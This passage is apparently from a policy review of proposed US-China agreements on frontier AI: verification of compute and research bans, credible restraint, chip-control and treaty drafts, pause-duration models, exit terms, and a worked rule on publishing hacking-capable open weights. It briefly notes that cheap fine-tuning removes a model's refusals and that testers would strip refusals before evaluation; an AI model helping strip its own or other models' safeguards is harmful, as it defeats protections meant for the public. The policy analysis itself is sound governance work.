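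Scher collected possible checks from arms control, law enforcement and other fields, and selected 28 of the most promising. He sorted them by purpose: finding secret projects, monitoring known organisations, checking how declared chips are used, and keeping dangerous models and ideas from spreading. Within each group, he ranked them by informally judging their costs and benefits. He had three kinds of violator in mind: a secret government project, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics working without permission.

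Checking compliance by tracking computing power looks difficult. About half of the improvements in method behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would often need a bigger, more visible cluster to know whether it had succeeded. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also limited, perhaps to tens of thousands, though this will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research.

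He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. For known companies, he prefers automatic review of their code, which could flag forbidden work without showing the rest to a foreign inspector. He also suggests checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods, so that a team that developed a method in secret would risk discovery if it used the method in a monitored data centre.

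Scher did not test any of the 28 checks. He also left open which research governments should ban, although that choice would determine how hard the ban was to enforce. He estimates that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. He also warns that governments could use some of the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Software that records everything on a researcher's computer would be an obvious example.

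His last group of measures bears most directly on the spread of capabilities, and it contains the weakest checks. Governments could require better security for model weights and limit what researchers publish. But Scher doubts that companies can keep out a well-resourced foreign state, and a valuable research idea may be short enough to explain in a conversation. He notes that these measures make a violation less likely but don't show whether one has happened, so they are not really verification.

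### Believing a promise without checking it

A government that can't prove it is keeping a promise can try to show that breaking it would harm its own interests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) applies this idea to an extreme situation, in which other countries fear that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to threaten their survival and might attack first to prevent it. The paper considers how Washington could convince them that it would not abuse such an advantage.

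Patell and Guest draw on research into how states make threats and promises credible, and work through the reasoning in a series of simple games. One state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It makes a promise, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the first state gains an overwhelming advantage and can either exploit it or not. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting the advantage, and m the penalty for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if

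m ≥ V

If an aggressive state gains 100 by breaking its word and loses only 20 in damage to its reputation, it comes out 80 ahead. A rival learns nothing when a state spends money in advance to look peaceful, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

Theorists call private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk" because anyone can give them. Patell and Guest still see value in regular talks, which provide fresh evidence of a government's intentions and a place to negotiate stronger commitments. For example, the United States could give Congress more control over a first strike, or instruct its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, it could keep many of its chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

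Verification would remain a problem, because to be fully reassured, a rival would need to be certain that none of the known American models could or would help with an attack, and that there were no secret ones. Patell and Guest conclude that a rival convinced of both American dominance and American hostility would be very hard to reassure. They think it more realistic that a rival would be unsure of at least one, in which case a few modest measures might be enough to keep it from attacking.

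They looked only at promises by the United States, not at mutual ones, and they don't claim that restraint is the best policy. Some of their measures depend on technology that doesn't exist. It is also unclear whether AI can give any country such an advantage.

The study is about the use of AI rather than its spread, but the difference between a loss accepted in advance and a later penalty applies to both. Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting Mythos, but this is poor evidence of what American intelligence agencies would do with the model. The threat of sanctions in 2015 was more persuasive because China would face them only if the theft continued.

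### Which limits on spread governments could check

Sacks's objection is too broad. Governments can already detect most very large data centres, and they could detect the publication of a forbidden model almost immediately. If the United States and China agreed that no company should publish weights that fail a particular hacking test, either government could download a new model and run the test itself. This would require no inspectors and reveal no secrets. But the government would find a violation only after the model's release, so the check could at most justify a penalty and discourage further violations.

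To prevent a dangerous release, the two governments would need to know that companies test their models beforehand. If willing, each could already show the other its licensing rules and the date and result of each test. Confirming the result on an unpublished model, or checking what runs in a known data centre, is much harder and would need confidential computing that both sides trust. These methods need years of development and trials, which could begin on ordinary chips and published models before there is any agreement to enforce. Scher and Thiergart list several kinds of research that must start early, and warn that very capable AI could make checks harder to design.

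Sacks is largely right about theft and distillation. A company may notice that someone has copied its weights or queried its model millions of times, but this rarely proves who did it or which government approved it. A rival's training data could settle a dispute over distillation, but no company will show that data to a competitor. The spread of research ideas leaves even less evidence. Promises in these areas would depend on intelligence, victims' records and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

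The United States and China would mostly be checking each other's efforts to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists, since neither can guarantee that no such group will obtain a dangerous model. Each can promise to license releases, prosecute thieves and close accounts. The other can check this through published laws, court cases and how its own requests for help are handled. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the two governments could check each other's domestic enforcement, although most limits on spread would depend on it.

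## 2025 and 2026: proposed agreements and whether they would hold

While governments were arranging a dialogue and an incident channel, researchers were drafting agreements that would set limits. One of the most detailed would control the spread of advanced chips. Two others would limit what the leading states build, and would restrict spread mainly to keep outsiders from overtaking those states. Both aim to delay superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work.

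### Chips, training runs and a shared ceiling

The chip proposal comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), which appeared online in July 2025. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries whose rules for frontier AI satisfied a new international agency. Those rules could eventually require a regulator's permission to release a model. The agreement would copy a rule from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material and equipment only under IAEA safeguards.

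Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would work because new generations make stockpiled chips uncompetitive within a few years. Few countries would have to take part, since many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies. A register of chips could begin with reports from just six firms, followed by random audits and then by security features in the chips.

China would probably be outside the agency at first, because of its dispute with the United States over export controls and because of American fears of espionage. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls do not. But the United States and its allies would decide who qualified, much as the nuclear powers did in 1968. The proposal also assumes that China is years or decades from making its own advanced chips. If Chinese chips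 are good enough for long training runs in 2027, withholding chips will be a much weaker threat. A country without advanced chips could also still download a published model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

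The limit is low partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The draft uses an estimate that the computing power needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in about four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient.

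The draft would keep chips from countries that stayed outside the agreement, but it would do little about models already on the internet. People could keep using those models, and could retrain them without telling anyone if they used fewer than 10²² operations, which is more than enough to remove a model's refusals. However, the draft's list of first steps includes a proposal for Washington and Beijing to agree on standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

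The third proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, was published in July 2026 and is better known as Plan A. It uses a story to describe what its forecasters think governments should do, not what they expect to happen. One of them, Thomas Larsen, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. They would then let companies train more capable models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same pace. Everyone would be allowed to use the results. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause at models as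 good as the best human experts and spend the following years learning how to build superintelligence safely.

In the story, China agrees partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This is plausible, but Washington might refuse because a tie would end its lead. The plan deals with that possibility by assuming that American leaders make only good decisions.

It also assumes that the two governments can trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about 5 per cent to remain untraced, but their estimate was for outside investigators working without Plan A's joint audits. Even 1.5 per cent of today's 20 million frontier chips is 300,000. If a government could hide that many chips together, and they performed like H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. The forecasters calculate that a secret project of this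 relative size would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

| | Main limit | Members | Enforcement | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Spread of advanced chips | Chip-making countries first, probably without China | No chips for countries that fail inspection | A country regains access when it complies |
| Draft treaty | Development of more capable AI | United States and China, then as many others as possible | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | No end date; 12 months' notice to leave |
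| Plan A | Pace of development | United States and China, with others as near-observers | Each side can disable the other's chips | Development towards superintelligence resumes around 2040 |

### Who would punish a violation

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. The council would have to approve any surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no such veto. Either country could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty.

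The remaining means of enforcement is self-help. The draft lets any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior approval. These include hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing the data centre, and would normally follow failed sanctions. The other members promise not to retaliate. The United States or China might keep that promise if the target were a small country's laboratory, but would be unlikely to if it were their own.

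Plan A would deter cheating by threatening chips instead of people. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives an example in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would accept a similar risk, so each government would expect to lose its computing power if it broke the deal. But either could also shut down the other's chips during a crisis over Taiwan, when much of the other's economy might depend on them.

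The "dry tinder" is the computing power that accumulates while the deal slows AI down. If the deal collapsed and the switches failed, both countries could restart with far more chips than they had when they signed, and AI could then advance extremely fast. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that this hardly matters to someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction. To someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent, a deal that collapsed might be worse than no deal.

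Even if the deal survived, the two governments would have to keep making joint decisions, such as whether a new model was safe enough to justify raising the ceiling. They could deadlock over that even if inspectors counted every chip correctly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and that fear of this should deter states from trying. This works only against a project that rivals can find and reach, which excludes a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

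### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long two rivals could keep a pause in AI development before one of them would do better by cheating. In the model, a country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag suggests. The leader has that long to detect a secret advance by the follower and respond.

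During a pause the models stay the same, but both countries keep adding chips. A country that cheats in the second year can therefore catch up faster than one that cheats in the first, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. Deterring this requires increasingly intensive monitoring, until the burden outweighs the pause's benefits.

If research speeds are constant, the catch-up time in months is

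T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, a is what the follower's own research adds each month, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 by learning. It is six months behind, but it would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. In the full model, with computing power doubling every six months, those 12 months shrink to 8.6 after a year of pause and 5.7 after two.

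The rest of the calculation concerns temptation. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a pause that both keep, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if caught in time. Let w be the number of months available to catch it, and m the average rate at which monitoring would detect cheating, per month. The chance of escaping is e^(−mw), so a country keeps its promise if

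2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.056. The window must then be at least 6.89 months. It falls below that in month 18.9, and from then on cooperation cannot be sustained in Gan's model. If the coefficient of 27 is halved, cooperation can last until month 31.8, and if it is doubled, the pause cannot begin.

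These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan assumed the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model also treats monitoring only as an expense, leaving out the danger that inspectors learn how to attack the country they inspect, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. Including that danger would probably shorten the pause. The standard of deterrence is also low, since at the minimum level of monitoring a cheat would still escape 68 per cent of the time.

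These dates are sensitive to the assumptions. If a government needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the 18.9 months fall to 10.9. If both countries do the same safety research during the pause and can verify it, they rise to 25.5, because keeping the agreement is then worth more. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no pause could start at the original monitoring cost.

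The threat to resume racing also has to be credible. When Gan uses the scenario's estimate that a race would end in catastrophe about 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a violation by racing. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until just after the tenth month.

Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than any of these results. The plan's joint control of the chip supply could help if the two governments used it to slow the growth of computing power, but as the plan stands, they would mostly control where the chips go.

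Limits on spread could also lengthen a pause. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost, but the result suggests that better protection against theft and distillation would help governments that hope to agree on a pause later.

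### Leaving an agreement

Finke compared the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental treaty regimes. None of the eight includes conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. The terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave, with notice periods that range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

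Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on the computing power used in training. A new organisation would spend that time working out what conditions would make it safe to relax the limit. If the members could not accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

The four-month withdrawal period is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would want to be free to resume before the data centre was finished, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching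 up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The draft treaty is much harder to leave. A member must give a year's notice and, during that year, destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be a legitimate target if it pursued superintelligence. These terms protect the countries that stay, but they give a government that wants to leave good reason to cheat quietly instead of giving notice. Finke's terms are more lenient, but a member could use the last months before expiry to prepare for a race.

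### A worked example: no release above a hacking threshold

In a narrower agreement, the United States and China could each promise to stop companies under their jurisdiction from publishing the weights of any model above an agreed level of hacking ability. The companies could still train such models, use them and sell access to them.

The promise would need a test, and the negotiators might use the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos completed in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a legal limit, because a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would score below three about 38 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts and a limit of 20 successes, the same model would score below 20 only about 1 per cent of the time.

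Testers would have to remove the model's refusals first, since anyone who downloads it can do the same. They should also be able to retrain it a little, because otherwise a company could publish a model just below the limit, along with data that would push it over. Each government could keep some versions of the exercise secret, so that developers couldn't train a model to fail them. For now, Finke prefers to limit computing power, because nobody has a measure of ability that withstands manipulation.

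The level at which a limit is set matters as much as the method. Open models would probably surpass Mythos before the talks ended, so negotiators would have to set the limit at a level that no model had reached when the talks began.

Chinese developers would bear most of the burden, since the leading American companies already keep their best weights private. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba would have to sell access to their best models instead of publishing them, and that takes chips they have trouble buying. Hospitals, universities and small countries that run open models on their own machines would also lose something.

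The rule would benefit both governments by making it harder for gangs to obtain tools for robbing banks or shutting down hospitals. China may need the extra time this provides more than the United States does, since Chinese companies cannot use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. But the rule would not ease Beijing's worry about American intelligence agencies. The United States would also gain commercially from weaker competition, and Chinese officials would notice. Because the two countries would gain similar safety while China would bear much more of the cost, the rule on its own would be a poor bargain for China.

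Either government could check compliance by downloading a new model and testing it, without inspectors. Leaks are harder to police, because a company could evade the rule by posting its weights anonymously and blaming thieves. The agreement would therefore need a minimum security standard and a duty to investigate leaks. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably keep out criminal syndicates.

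A company in a third country, such as France or the United Arab Emirates, could publish a model above the limit and win the users Chinese companies had given up. One such release would defeat the rule everywhere. Few companies outside the two leading countries have enough computing power to train such a model from scratch, but one might distil it from an existing model through paid access. Washington and Beijing could respond with Belfield's method, selling and renting advanced chips only to countries that adopted the same rule. Those countries would want something in return, as the states without nuclear weapons did in 1968. The obvious offer is assured access to models that the two leading countries host, with a promise not to repeat the sudden shut-off of June 2026.

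**What might balance the bargain.** Washington would have to offer Beijing something too.

| American offer | Benefit to China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning of flaws that American models find in Chinese software | Safer banks and networks | American spies may want to use the flaws |
| Access to hacking models for a few Chinese defenders | The same, and sooner | The model could help attackers |
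| More advanced chips, in instalments | Enough computing power to sell access to models | Narrows the American lead |
| A waiting period instead of a permanent ban | Companies can still publish, but later | Dangerous weights come out eventually |

Chips would be the strongest inducement and the easiest to withdraw, since Washington could cancel the next shipment if a Chinese company published a forbidden AI model. But in Gan's model, giving the follower more computing power shortens any later pause. Washington also rejected a trade of chips for safety in 2024.

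A waiting period looks easier to agree on. Both governments could let a company publish an open model 12 months after a closed model first passed the test. Open models now trail closed ones by seven months, so the rule would give software makers about five extra months to repair flaws, and Chinese companies could keep releasing open models. Warnings about flaws in Chinese software would make those months more valuable to Beijing. American companies could share the burden by selling their strongest models only to vetted customers during the same period, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

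The rule would need its own notice period, because a state could otherwise leave and, on the same day, let its companies publish everything they had held back. Finke's four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. The period for this rule should depend on how long banks and hospitals need to install fixes, which could well be longer.

### The case against, and the replies

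Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. According to Friedman, individual Plan A authors give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and their own analysis gives the deal about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. In Gan's summary of the plan, the deal begins in 2029 and the pause ends in 2040, so the deal would have to last 11 years.

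Astral Codex Ten replies that governments adopt new policies in a crisis, and that somebody should have a plan ready. Mythos offers some support for this, since it revived official talks within six weeks. But the two governments then agreed only on a dialogue and a channel, so another shock of that size may not be enough to produce a treaty.

Others object that slowing AI would delay medicines and economic growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks. That reply will convince only people who think those risks are large. The draft treaty concedes more than Kokotajlo does, acknowledging that it would sacrifice useful AI and give up the American lead. A rule on publication would avoid most of these losses because companies could keep developing and selling their models.

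Chip tracking and interviews with researchers also raise concerns about government power, because they would give officials new ways to watch people. According to the draft treaty, however, superintelligence built in a race might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This supports some public control, but it doesn't show that the treaty's particular powers would be safe in every member state. Testing models before publication would require much less surveillance.

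The best objection to the release rule is that defenders use open models too, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Governments could require companies to provide vetted defenders with versions of their closed models that don't refuse to analyse attacks. But they would have to set that up before the rule took effect, and a small hospital in a poor country might never get through the vetting.

Better training methods would also gradually weaken the rule. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If the requirement kept falling by two-thirds a year, a thousand H100s could train a model with that ability in about a month by the end of 2030. At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $30 million, which many companies could afford. The rule would therefore delay the spread of such abilities by a few years at most. That would still help against hacking, because software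 makers can fix their products in that time. Delay would help less against biological weapons, which the draft treaty cites as a possible case where attack stays cheap and defence impractical.
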